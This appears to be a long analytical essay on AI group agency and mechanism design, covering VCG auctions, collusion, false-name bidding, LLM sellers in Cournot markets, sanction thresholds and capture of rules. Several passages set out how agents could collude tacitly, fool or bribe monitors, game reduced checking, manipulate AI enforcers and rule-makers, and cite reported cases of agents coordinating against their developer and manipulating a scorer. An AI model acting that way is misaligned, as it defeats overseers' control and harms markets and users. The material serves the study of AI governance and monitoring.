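|---|---|---|
| VCG | 5 | 6 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Random dictator | 2, 4 or 9 | 2, 4 or 12 |

The VCG country acts like an agent that cares about the sum of its citizens' utilities. The median country acts like its middle citizen, although a larger change could make a different citizen the middle one. In the simulation, the one-agent model can fit the VCG countries exactly because the summed utility has the same form as each citizen's own, so the remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect learning.

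A country with a random dictator draws one citizen at random for each decision and does what that citizen wants. The citizen may be different each time, and even an observer who knows everyone's preferences can't predict who will be drawn. The country fails the test because it has no lasting aim.

### Honesty is best under all three rules

Citizens do best by being honest under all three rules, so a reason to lie doesn't explain why the random-dictator countries failed. The appendix to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* makes this claim about honesty for the VCG rule and doesn't discuss the question for the other two. Under the median rule, each citizen has one favourite level and likes others less the further they are from it. As with the guesses about the ox, exaggerating can't bring the median closer to what a citizen wants. Under random dictator, a citizen's vote matters only if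 that citizen is drawn, and then it decides the outcome, so citizens have no reason to vote for anything but their favourite.

All three rules are therefore strategy-proof within each country, if other countries' pollution is held fixed. (If other countries reacted to citizens' reports, a citizen might gain by pretending to want more pollution, so that the others cut back.) Since each country acts as one agent under only two of the three rules, incentive compatibility alone doesn't determine whether a group is an agent.

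Incentives aren't necessary for the result either. If training had made the two citizens honest, a designer could add up their reported utilities without charging anybody, and the country would still choose q = 3. The country is predictable as one agent because a rule combines its citizens' preferences in the same way every time. The payments matter only because they lead citizens to report those preferences accurately.

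### Is prediction enough?

A critic could reply that the test is far too easy. A thermostat's behaviour is also easy to predict by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. The VCG country adds up numbers and picks the largest total. It can't weigh reasons for and against polluting less, or respond if a designer abolishes the vote.

Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency, and they contrast their test with richer philosophical accounts. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) notes that such accounts generally require much more than coordination. Fourie describes three recurring defences of collective agency, which appeal to features of the collective, such as French's decision structure, to solidarity and shared intentions, or to the benefits individuals get from membership. The VCG country and the society of modules have a decision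 structure, but their members don't need solidarity or shared intentions.

However, part of the critic's reply is too demanding. A chess program can't change its goal of winning, yet many people would still call it an agent. List and Pettit's three conditions don't require an agent to be able to change its aims or repair its own machinery. People can't always do these things either. A smoker, for example, may be unable to stop wanting cigarettes.

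Group agency can be weak or strong. A group is a weak agent if its choices respond to changes as a single agent's would. It is a strong agent if it can also preserve its aim, revise it and find new ways to pursue it, without relying on somebody else to run the rules. The critic is right that the VCG country and the society of modules are not strong agents, but they are weak ones.

A weak agent can still do harm. If a society of modules earns rewards for sales, it may find a profitable plan that involves misleading customers, even if no module could carry out the plan alone. But a designer can stop a weak agent by changing the reward or switching off the auction, whereas a strong one might resist.

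The modules in the two-step example would have little reason to resist if the designer shut the auction down. Since each has a clone, the winning preparer receives 10 and pays 10, and the winning finisher earns 10 and pays 10, so neither has a profit to lose. Without clones, the preparer would pay only 4, the quick module's bid, and the finisher would pay nothing, so they would gain 6 and 10. If they could plan far enough ahead, they would then have a reason to keep the auction running and to keep new rivals out. Strong competition can therefore make a society better at acting as one agent while leaving its members less profit to protect.

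### How this fits with the voting theorems

Dietrich and List showed that without payments, no acceptable strategy-proof rule can guarantee consistent group judgments on connected questions. The VCG rule only appears to contradict this result, because it compares whole outcomes instead of settling one proposition at a time, and it charges agents for their influence.

The three monitors from the discursive dilemma show the difference. Monitor 1 accepts both p (the seller exchanged price plans) and q (an auction was open), monitor 2 only p, and monitor 3 only q. Let the designer offer them the four consistent sets of verdicts and ask how much each set is worth to them. If monitors 2 and 3 value every verdict they agree with at 1, and monitor 1 values every such verdict at 2, the totals are:

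| Verdict on p | Verdict on q | Did the seller break the rule? | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Yes | No | No | 6 |
| No | Yes | No | 6 |
| No | No | No | 4 |

The group chooses the first set and finds the seller guilty. Monitor 1 pays 2, because the others could have had a total value of 4 without it and now get 2. The group can't contradict itself, because all four options are consistent. No monitor gains by lying about its values.

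But if monitor 2 were the one that cared twice as much, the group would find the seller innocent on the same evidence. The VCG rule gives more weight to members with more at stake, even if other members know more. It can give a group a coherent aim without making the group's beliefs accurate, so a population governed by it could choose as consistently as a single agent while being worse informed than some of its members.

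### Memory, money and control over the aim

Three additions would bring a weak group agent closer to a strong one. They are a memory that outlasts single decisions, a common purse, and the power to revise the group's aim. A firm has all three:

| | VCG country | Society of modules | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses as one agent would | Yes | Yes, under the right bids | Mostly |
| Memory | None between votes | Learned bids | Accounts, minutes and files |
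| Common purse | No | No | Yes |
| Can revise its own aim | No | No | Yes, through its board or owners |

Even a very small shared memory can make a difference. Kwee and colleagues put their agents in a maze with food in the middle. The agents could see only the neighbouring squares, so two positions looked identical to them, although the right move was east from one and west from the other. The researchers added a shared memory that stored a single 0 or 1. After about 1,000 runs, the agents had learned to set it to 0 on the left side of the maze and 1 on the right. One agent then moved east when it read 0, and another moved west when it read 1. In List and Pettit's terms, the stored number functioned as a tiny group-level representation of the world.

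A larger memory could also contain a representation of the group. The agents that communicated against OpenAI's intentions in July 2026 came closer to this than any auction described here. According to *The Hermon Moment*, they recognised offices, followed shared conventions and issued instructions in the name of a collective interest. One agent did much of the coordinating but did not create the project alone. The paper doesn't claim that the agents' message board met every criterion for corporate agency. But the agents treated the group's conventions as reasons to act, whereas Chang and colleagues' modules need no information about the society except what it will pay.

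A common purse would let a group buy computing power, replace members that leave and pay for its own protection. The VCG rule makes it difficult for a small group to have one, because the designer has to take the payments out of the group to keep its members honest. In the country with two citizens, each pays 1. Suppose these payments go into a purse that the country spends on things both citizens value equally, so that each gets half of the total back. The first citizen now gains by claiming that its utility is −q². Pollution falls to 2, which is worth 4 to it. Both citizens pay 4, and the first gets half of the 8 back, so it ends up with 4, compared with 3 if it tells the truth.

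This protection weakens as the group grows. With a thousand citizens, each would get back only a thousandth of the purse and would gain very little by lying. A large population could therefore keep the payments among its members and still be almost perfectly honest. Tomašev and colleagues' proposal for governing AI agents already includes a kind of purse, an insurance pool that would receive confiscated deposits.

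Control over the aim probably matters most. Chang and colleagues trained a society to reach a green square, then moved the reward to a blue one. The society adapted much faster than a single learner that chose among the same skills. A designer would want this, because the society pursued whatever aim the designer set. If the modules could set the reward themselves, the designer could no longer redirect them, and the society's ability to find new plans quickly would serve whatever aim the modules chose.

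A group could acquire these features gradually. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI group agents, such as fully automated corporations, might emerge from markets for AI services as well as from deliberate design. If the earlier auction for machine hours had thousands of bidders, its operator might keep a record of past jobs to estimate demand, then use the revenue to buy more machines, and later let the agents vote on which kinds of job should have priority. Each step would be a sensible improvement to the service, but together they would give the population a memory, shared funds and some control over its purpose. An agent that needed a machine hour would still do best, or very nearly so, by bidding what the hour was worth to it.

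## Can agents combine against the rules?

A strategy-proof rule makes honesty the best choice for each agent acting alone, but it can still reward agents that lie together. The VCG rule is surprisingly vulnerable to this kind of collusion.

### Two losing bidders who win for free

Suppose two machine hours are for sale. Agent A's job needs both hours and is worth 10. Agents B and C each have a job that needs one hour and is worth 2. If everyone is honest, A wins because 10 is more than 4, and it pays 4, the total value B and C would have gotten without A.

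Now suppose B and C each bid 10 for one hour. Their total of 20 beats A's 10, so they win. The other bidders' winning bids would total 10 with or without B, so under the formula B causes no loss and pays nothing. C pays nothing for the same reason. B and C each gain 2, the seller loses the 4 that A would have paid, and two jobs worth 4 in total displace a job worth 10.

Neither agent could have done this alone. If B bids 10 while C honestly bids 2, they still win, but B pays 8 for an hour that is worth 2 to it, because each agent's lie lowers only the other's price. But the deal is fairly stable. Once C has bid 10, B gets its hour for free whether it bids 10 or 2, so it gains nothing by backing out. C only has to trust B not to back out through carelessness or spite, which would leave C paying 8.

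The example is a smaller version of one in Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, which uses such weaknesses to explain why hardly anyone uses the VCG rule for large sales. The problem arises because A wants both hours or neither. If A valued each hour at 5 even without the other, B would be taking an hour from A and would have to pay 5 for something worth 2.

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that losing bidders can't gain by lying together if the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. If one bidder's preferences break this condition, the other bidders can have values that make a joint lie profitable. AI agents' preferences will often break it, because a job may need a machine, a dataset and a licence, and any two are useless without the third. Bidding for packages is also most useful in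 these cases.

Even when the items are substitutes, winning bidders can collude. Suppose one agent values a morning hour at 10, an afternoon hour at 9 and both at 18, while another values the afternoon hour at 10, the morning hour at 9 and both at 18. If both bid honestly, each gets its favourite hour, pays 8 and gains 2. If each claims to have no use for the other's favourite, they get the same hours free and gain 10 each.

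### One agent under two names

B and C can be the same agent. Suppose agent D values one hour at 2 and both at 4, so it would lose to A if it bid honestly. If D opens two accounts and bids 10 from each, for a different hour, it wins both hours for nothing and gains 4. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call this false-name bidding. They had in mind people with several e-mail addresses, and point out that it is easier than collusion because another address costs almost nothing. D also doesn't need to find, trust or pay a partner.

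False names can also help a bidder that would have won anyway. In one of the paper's examples, an agent values each of two items at 7 and both at 14, while its only rival values the pair at 12. The agent wins both items and pays 12 if it bids under one name. If it uses two names, each bidding 7 for a different item, it pays 5 per item, or 10 in total.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for packages can always choose the best outcome and also make honest bidding under a single name the best strategy. Suppose A values the two hours together at 10, and B and C now each value one hour at 8. The best outcome is for B and C to win. The auction can't charge B more than 2, because B could report a value just above 2 and still win, and a bidder free to stay away won't pay more than it reported. The same limit applies to C.

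Now replace B and C with one agent that values each hour at 8. It could use two names to win both hours for at most 4, so an auction that makes false names pointless must also charge it at most 4 when it uses one name. But then an agent that values each hour at only 4, and should lose to A, can claim to value each at 8. It wins both hours, which together are worth 8 to it, for at most 4.

A copied AI agent makes a more convincing false identity than an e-mail address, because it can negotiate, answer questions and build up a good record of its own. Its operator can start thousands of copies for the price of the computing time. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that the members of a large collective might all be copies of a single base agent, sharing information at very high speed. An auctioneer who sees only the bids can't tell whether such copies serve one principal bidding under false names, or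 different principals, in which case they are separate bidders who may find it unusually easy to collude.

The VCG rule can even give agents a reason to appear separate. Suppose B and C each value one hour at 10 and bid honestly. They win and pay nothing. If they merged into one firm, it would have to pay 10, the value A loses, so merging would be worthwhile only if it raised the total value of their jobs by more than 10. Ausubel and Milgrom present this as a distortion of business decisions. It also makes the number of registered bidders a poor guide to how many agents are really making decisions.

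### Sellers that never talk to each other

Unlike the agents discussed so far, agents in repeated markets may not need to agree on a plan to collude. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that learning agents can come to collude without communicating, and that the classical definitions of strategy-proofness for coalitions don't cover this.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues studied language models as sellers in Cournot competition, where sellers compete by choosing how much to produce. In each round, two sellers each decide how much of products X and Y to make. Each product's price is 100 minus half the sellers' combined output of it. Seller 1 can make X for 40 a unit and Y for 50, while seller 2 can make X for 50 and Y for 40.

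| | Price of each product | Profit per seller in each round |
|---|---|---|
| The sellers compete in both products | 63 | 1,444 |
| Each makes only the product it makes more cheaply | 70 | 1,800 |

Under the second arrangement, seller 2 could earn an extra 200 in one round by making some of product X. But seller 1 would see this and could go back to competing, and seller 2 would then lose 356 in every later round. A seller that expects many more rounds therefore does best by leaving the other's product alone. Buyers pay more as a result, although nobody has proposed anything and each seller is only pursuing its own interest.

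Pierucci and colleagues used a market of this kind in January 2026 to test their governance graph, the published set of rules in which sanctions depend on an agent's legal state. They tested all six pairings of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), including each model with itself. The sellers could see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes, but could not send messages. The first condition had no rules against collusion. In the second, the sellers' prompts banned it. In the third, a program watched the market and gave warnings, then fines, and finally a suspension to sellers that appeared to be dividing it. The researchers ran each condition 90 times.

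They scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much each seller specialised in one product and how much one seller dominated each product. A run in which the sellers divided the market completely, as in the table above, would score 4.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scoring 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
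| Runs scoring 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The sanctions lowered the score in all six combinations. If they made no difference, this would happen about once in 64 experiments. The written ban had no reliable effect. Under it, Grok-4 Fast's average fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

These results are good evidence that a monitor with the power to fine can stop sellers from dividing a market, but weaker evidence that agents read the rules, see that collusion is unprofitable and never try it. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took no action in only nine runs. The sellers seem to have learned mostly from being caught. Each round, they also received a notice with their status and guidance on how to return to good standing, so some of the improvement may be due to the advice instead of the fines.

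A bigger concern is that the score can miss sellers who keep prices high without dividing the market. Suppose both sellers make 30 units of each product. The price is then 70, the same as when they divide the market, and each seller earns 1,500, more than under competition. But neither seller specialises or dominates, so the run would score 0. The monitoring program had a separate alarm for sellers whose quantities stay too similar, but the score would not have shown whether that alarm worked. Average profits did fall by 16 per cent under the sanctions, which suggests more competition, though the fines account for part of the fall.

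Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds. They also want tests with three or more sellers and with sellers that can talk to each other. Such tests matter because the sellers in this experiment had few ways to work together against the monitor. The sellers were also small, fast models, and more capable ones may be better at finding gaps in the rules.

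### How large must a sanction be?

Pierucci and colleagues give a condition for deterring collusion:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is what an agent gains by colluding, p is the chance that the monitor detects the collusion and acts, and S is how much the agent loses if sanctioned. If an agent gains 10 and the monitor catches it half the time, the sanction must be above 20 for collusion to produce a loss on average. If the monitor catches it one time in ten, the sanction must be above 100.

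In the experiment, the fines rose from 35 per cent of a seller's profit for the round to 75 and then 100 per cent. In the market with products X and Y, a colluding seller earns 1,800 a round, of which 356 comes from the collusion. The lowest fine would be 630, which deters the seller only if the chance of detection is at least 57 per cent. With the highest fine, 1,800, a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough.

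The condition includes only the gain from a single round to set against the sanction, but a monitor usually needs several rounds to build a case. In runs with at least one sanction, the first took effect in about the fifth round. If an agent gains 10 a round for five rounds and the monitor then has an even chance of catching it, the sanction has to be above 100.

A group that shares its gains is harder to deter than its members would be on their own. Suppose three agents would each gain 10 from a deal that requires one of them to do something the monitor can see. With a sanction of 25 and a 50% chance of detection, that agent would lose 12.5 on average, so its own gain of 10 wouldn't be enough to make it take part. But the three gain 30 in total, so the other two can easily compensate it for the risk. To stop them, the designer needs a sanction above 60, or a way to penalise all three for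 what one did. Penalising the whole group would work better, but it would sometimes punish agents that merely traded with the culprit.

### What other experiments have found

Language models have colluded in more than one market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies markets with several different models, builds on earlier work by Fish and colleagues. In that work, pricing agents soon charged more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to coordinate and they couldn't communicate. The agents mentioned a fear of price wars in their written plans, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how much they colluded.

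Developers who try to improve their agents may make collusion worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents settled into stable collusion when a program repeatedly revised their instructions, and that they carried their strategies over to new markets. But the strategies were written in plain language, so a designer who could inspect the instructions might notice them.

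Mixing different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. In the governance-graph experiment, mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences in size can strengthen collusion, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows. Törnberg's proposal to draw reviewers from different model families may still prevent shared mistakes.

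*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also found that a simple instruction to avoid tacit collusion changed the outcome. The written ban in the governance-graph experiment, by contrast, failed. The two studies used different markets, models and wording, any of which could explain the difference. A written ban takes little effort to add, so a designer might as well include one, but it is too unreliable to replace enforcement.

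### When does a coalition become a group agent?

The two sellers who divide the market make each product where it costs less, and they choose the same quantities and prices as a single firm with two factories would. By the test of Jørgensen and colleagues, the pair counts as one agent only if it would also respond to changes as that firm would.

Suppose seller 1's cost of making X rises from 40 to 60. A single firm with enough capacity would move all production of X to the second factory, where a unit costs 50. Two sellers who merely stay out of each other's markets can't do this, because seller 1 would have to give up its only product without compensation. Their arrangement would probably collapse instead, because seller 2 earns 1,800 by staying out of X but could now earn 1,889 by competing in both products.

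If the sellers could pay each other, seller 2 could take over X and pay seller 1 to stay out, leaving both better off than under competition. The pair would then pass the test for this change. It would be a weak group agent whose aim is the sellers' joint profit, even though the market's rules gave nobody that aim.

In two recent papers, Google DeepMind researchers expect group agents to arise mainly as automated firms. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI agents can form firms as people do, and that such firms may have beliefs and aims that differ from their members'. *From AGI to ASI* adds that automated firms may be able to grow with less bureaucracy than human ones. A human chief executive depends on layers of managers because no human can talk to 10,000 employees, but an AI chief executive could. It is less clear whether a firm made of copies of one model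 would be much cleverer than its members, since human organisations gain a lot from their members' different skills.

An automated firm doesn't necessarily break any rules. If it bids under its own name, the VCG rule gives it the same reason to bid honestly as any other bidder, taking the other bids as given. But a designer who wants to avoid any collective agent has failed as soon as such a firm joins the market, even if it bids honestly. If the designer only wants the market to work well, there is more reason to worry about a firm that poses as fifty independent agents.

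It may also be hard to tell when a group agent has formed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that solve problems no member could solve alone. They think a group agent may form gradually, so monitors should follow trends as well as thresholds. Tracking individual members is unreliable because operators can delete agents, restart them or replace them with copies while the cluster continues, much as a firm survives when its staff leave.

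Watching for such clusters would reveal a capable automated firm but could miss a cartel, since the two sellers exchange no messages and solve no difficult problems. The governance graph's monitor has the opposite weakness, because it tracks market shares and would miss a powerful group that competes hard. A designer worried about both cartels and powerful groups needs both kinds of monitoring.

### What can a designer do?

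Verified identity is the most direct remedy for false names. Tomašev and colleagues would tie every agent to its legal owner, including agents that other agents create. An auctioneer could then treat all of an owner's agents as one bidder, and agent D would lose to A as it should. But participants would give up their anonymity, and somebody would have to run a register that everyone depends on, which raises the question of who controls it.

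Verified identity would not stop B and C from colluding, because they have different owners. Yokoo and colleagues show that protection against false names does not guarantee protection against groups, or vice versa. The sale of the morning and afternoon hours is safe from false names as long as every possible bidder sees the hours as substitutes, but the two winners can still collude. If the auctioneer instead sets a price of 6 for one hour and holds a lottery among everyone willing to pay it, no group can benefit all its members by lying, unless they pay each other. But an agent with two rivals can raise its chance of winning from one in three to eight in ten by entering under eight names.

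Changing the auction can help, but the hours may then not go to the agents who value them most. The simplest change is to sell both hours as a single lot in Vickrey's auction. D then gains nothing from a second name, because an extra bid can only raise the price. But if A values the lot at 10 and B and C each value one hour at 8, A wins, even though giving B and C an hour each would create 6 more units of value. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), by the same three researchers, presents a more flexible rule that keeps honesty the best strategy even when agents can use false names. In simulations it did better than always selling everything together, but it doesn't guarantee the best outcome.

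Rules that make honest bidding easy can also make collusion easy. Suppose A, B and C want a single hour, worth 10, 8 and 5 to them, and A and B agree not to compete. In Vickrey's auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, A bids 10 and B stays silent, so A pays 5 instead of 8 and can share the saving with B. B can't profitably break the agreement, because outbidding A would cost it 10. If winners paid their own bids, A would benefit only by lowering its bid to just above C's, and B could then outbid it at a profit. *Bidder collusion* proves more generally that a group whose budget balances on average can suppress all competition among its members in Vickrey's auction, but not when winners pay their own bids.

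Klemperer (2002) finds ascending auctions very vulnerable to collusion too, and considers ending them with a round of sealed bids. The ascending clock format brought the weaker language models closest to honest bidding, although bidders in that experiment couldn't see when rivals dropped out, which would make signalling harder. A designer may therefore have to choose between a format that prevents individual mistakes and one that prevents collusion. As models get better at working out their best bids, they need less help from the format, and the argument for making collusion difficult becomes stronger.

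Tomašev and colleagues propose searching transaction records for suspicious patterns, such as money that moves in a circle, to detect collusion that no auction format prevents. This could expose a group that shares its gains through payments. It is less useful against sellers that avoid competing with each other, because they make no such payments. A monitor then has to judge from prices and quantities alone whether two sellers specialise because they are colluding or because each is better at making one product. Pierucci and colleagues set their monitor to avoid false alarms, which could discourage normal competition, and accepted that it would miss some collusion in the early rounds.

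Finally, a designer can limit how much any group may own. Tomašev and colleagues suggest taxing excessive accumulation of computing power. Such a tax would restrain a dangerous group even if nobody knew its goals, but it would restrain a useful group just as much.

Limits also give groups a reason to hide. If no owner may buy more than ten hours a day, an automated firm that wants fifty can set up five companies, each with its own verified agents. A register of legal owners would show five small buyers. To enforce the limit, the designer would need evidence that all five follow the same plan, for example that they change their bids together when only one has received new information.

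## Can agents capture or rewrite the rules?

An agent that can't get what it wants under the rules may try to change them. It could bribe an enforcer, mislead the people who revise the rules, or buy influence over whoever appoints those people. These are forms of capture, in which participants gain control over how the rules are written, interpreted, enforced or revised. Mechanism design usually leaves capture out, because it takes the rules as fixed and assumes the designer will apply them as promised.

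Ostrom's distinction between three levels of rules, which Törnberg adopts for AI institutions, shows where capture can happen:

| Level | What the rules settle | Example from the machine-hour auction | A route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Everyday decisions | The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid | Corrupt or deceive whoever runs the auction |
| Collective-choice | Who may change the everyday rules, and how | The operator resets the minimum price using past bids | Stage the behaviour the operator looks at, or pay for a favourable change |
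| Constitutional | Who holds that authority, and for what purpose | The data centre's owners appoint the operator | Win the owners' votes, or make them dependent on the agents |

### An operator who cheats

In Vickrey's auction, A bids 10 for the machine hour, B bids 8, and A pays 8. If bids are private, A sees only its own bid and the price. The operator could then claim that the second-highest bid was 9.90 and collect an extra 1.90 without A being able to tell.

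In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call this kind of cheating safe because everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the operator can't gain from safe cheating. Human auctioneers do cheat this way. One in Connecticut admitted charging an elderly customer his full mailed bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. If agents expected this every time, Vickrey's auction would in effect make winners pay their own bids, and A would do better to bid less than 10. The auction is therefore strategy-proof only if bidders can trust the operator.

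An auction where winners pay their own bids is credible because the operator can't charge the winner more than it bid without the winner noticing, and would lose money by selling to a lower bidder.

An ascending auction can also be credible, even if the operator talks to each bidder separately. Suppose B drops out at 8 and the operator considers pretending that B is still bidding to push the price up to 9. As far as the operator knows, A's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 8 and 12, so there is a one in four chance that A will leave before 9 and the operator will sell nothing. Lying therefore brings in 6.75 on average, less than the 8 from an honest sale. At low prices, however, lying can bring in more. If the last rival leaves at 4, pushing the price to 6 brings in 4.50 on average. The operator therefore has to announce a minimum price of 6 at the start to remove the temptation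 to lie. But if the three agents' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12, all three will be below 6 one time in eight, and the hour will go unused.

Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximises revenue can have any two of the following properties but not all three:

| Auction | Each bidder acts only once | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
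| Winner pays second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending, with a minimum price | No | Yes | Yes |

The proof assumes that bidders have private values, that only winners pay, and that the operator communicates privately with each bidder. If all bidders announced their bids simultaneously, the operator couldn't misreport them, but the agents would reveal their principals' business to competitors. Publishing only the final price wouldn't prevent misreporting, because each losing bidder may believe that somebody else placed the second-highest bid. The operator could also invent that bidder, which would be easy if it ran the register that verifies agents' identities.

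*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the best auction where winners pay their own bids stops being credible if only the seller knows its own costs. For example, an operator that already has a bid of 7 could falsely tell the next bidder that high electricity costs have raised the minimum price to 8. An ascending auction remains credible in this setting.

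*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* also considers secret deals between the seller and one bidder. Suppose A, which values the hour at 10, bids 6.67, and a rival that values it at 10.50 bids 7. If the operator tips A off, A can bid 7.01 and win, then share its gain with the operator. The tip would be useless in an ascending auction, where the rival would keep bidding until the price reached 10.50. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) argues that a seller's announcement that it will accept no price above a certain level isn't credible.

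### Enforcers with interests of their own

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) argues that an equilibrium does not enforce itself, because a participant who cannot gain by switching to another legal strategy may still gain by switching to an illegal one. He calls the game with only legal moves the legal game, and the game with every feasible move the true game. Vickrey's proof covers only the legal game, so it does not apply to an agent that runs its job on a stolen machine. The designer needs enforcers to make such illegal moves unattractive.

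An enforcer can be corrupt, so the designer may hire a second enforcer to watch the first, a third to watch the second, and so on. Hurwicz thinks this chain can end. Sometimes a physical device does the enforcing, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption. Ambitious officials can expose corruption to advance their careers, as some did with an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Hurwicz also thinks a few people with power have ethical standards that rule out corruption, and he calls them intervenors.

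For AI agents, the closest thing to the spikes is a machine that refuses any job without a valid key. An intervenor would be an AI monitor that enforces the rules because it has good values, but governing by incentives was meant to remove the need for good values. The Oracle that Pierucci and colleagues use to detect violations could be either kind. If it is a simple program that checks numbers against thresholds, it has no interests to corrupt but can't judge unfamiliar cases. A language model could judge them, but it might have preferences of its own. It would also read the agents' messages, so an agent could write one to influence it. Törnberg warns that manuscripts and reviews could become ways to manipulate the AI agents that evaluate them.

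Hurwicz also describes three guards who watch each other in a circle. This works if each guard watches successfully. Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking a rule and offers each guard 3 to keep quiet. If the designer pays 4 to the first guard to report it, a guard that expects the others to keep quiet does better by reporting.

The circle is weaker if the guards are copies of one model and expect to make the same decision. Each guard gets 3 if all stay silent, but an average of only 1.33 if all report, because they have equal chances of getting a single reward of 4. They therefore take the bribe. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the reward above 9, which would give the guards a stronger reason to invent violations.

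### Behaviour staged for the rule-makers

Agents can also influence the rules without corrupting anyone, if the operator revises the rules based on past behaviour. Suppose A is the only agent that wants machine hours at night, and each hour is worth 10 to it. Tonight's minimum price is 4, and for the next ten nights the operator will set the minimum at 80 per cent of A's bid tonight.

| A's bid tonight | A's gain tonight | Minimum price afterwards | A's gain over the next ten nights | Total |
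|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 26 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 60 | 66 |

Each night's auction is strategy-proof on its own, but A does much better by bidding low tonight. The operator can fix this by basing A's minimum price on other agents' bids, as Vickrey's price depends only on rivals' bids. This would not work against a group of agents that all bid low to bring down each other's minimum prices.

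Sanctions can have the same weakness. Suppose an agent gains 10 each time it cheats and is fined 25 if caught. If the monitor checks half of all rounds, the average fine per round of cheating is 12.50, which is more than the agent gains. If the monitor rewards twenty clean rounds by checking only one round in ten afterward, the average fine falls to 2.50. An agent that knows this can behave well for twenty rounds and then gain an average of 7.50 a round by cheating, at least until the monitor catches it.

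In *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University points out that AI now helps to design the rules too, because programs can test millions of possible rules on simulated participants. If those participants were copies of the agents that would later take part, they could fake their behaviour in the simulations too. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation organised efforts to manipulate the system that scored them, according to Törnberg, who draws on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

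### When is a rule change worth buying?

Suppose a rule change, such as a lower fee, would be worth 2 a round to each of 50 agents for 1,000 rounds, and would cost 20,000 in lobbying or bribes. Each agent would gain 2,000, so none would pay for the change alone. Together they would gain 100,000. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 400 and end up 1,600 better off.

But each agent would rather let the others pay. If the other 49 buy the change, an agent that contributes nothing gains the full 2,000. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to secure shared benefits for this reason, and that smaller groups find it easier. Here, eleven agents could buy the change for about 1,818 each, leaving each with a net gain of 182. If one withdrew, the other ten would pay 2,000 each and only break even, so none of the eleven could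 count on the rest to go ahead without it.

The people who lose from the change may not resist it. Suppose each of 10,000 users loses 0.02 a round. Over the whole period they lose 200,000 together, twice what the agents gain, but each user loses only 20, which may not be worth the effort of learning about the change. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) used this kind of imbalance to explain why industries often get regulation that benefits them at the public's expense.

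AI agents could overcome Olson's free-rider problem more easily than people. If all 50 agents are copies of one model and expect to make the same decision, each expects to gain 1,600 by paying and nothing by refusing. It is uncertain whether real models reason this way when they act for different principals, but they may not need to. They could use a program that holds their contributions and refunds everyone unless all 50 pay. An agent that refused would miss out on its own gain of 1,600.

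A single firm would also buy the change without any partners if its agents received more than a fifth of the total gain. A market that rewards its best traders may therefore make some of them rich enough to control it. If agents captured the constitutional rules, they could also revise the purpose of the whole population, as a strong group agent can.

The designer can make capture less profitable by limiting how long a rule lasts. All 50 agents together gain 100 a round, so they need 200 rounds to recover their 20,000. If every rule expired after 150 rounds, the change would not be worth buying even if they all contributed. But frequent renewals would give agents more opportunities to stage their behaviour and make it harder for firms to plan.

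### Rules that would choose themselves

A designer could try to avoid capture by letting the participants choose the rules openly, but if they use their voting rule to decide which voting rule to have, it may lose to another. Suppose agents A, B and C share a machine and have to pick one of five schedules. Each agent gives 4 points to its favourite schedule, 3 to the next and so on down to 0.

| | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
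|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | P | Q | R | S | T |
| Agent B | P | Q | R | S | T |
| Agent C | T | Q | R | S | P |

Schedule Q wins with 9 points against 8 for P. Suppose the agents then use the same points rule to decide whether to keep it or let A make every decision. A would choose P, which both A and B prefer to Q. They therefore vote to make A a dictator, and under the points rule their votes are enough to replace it. This example comes from Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*.

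A rule is self-selective if it would choose itself over its rivals when people rank the rules by the results they would produce. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, considers rules that treat all options alike and pick an option whenever everyone ranks it first. With three or more options, the only such rules that are self-selective against every possible set of rivals, whatever people prefer, are dictatorships.

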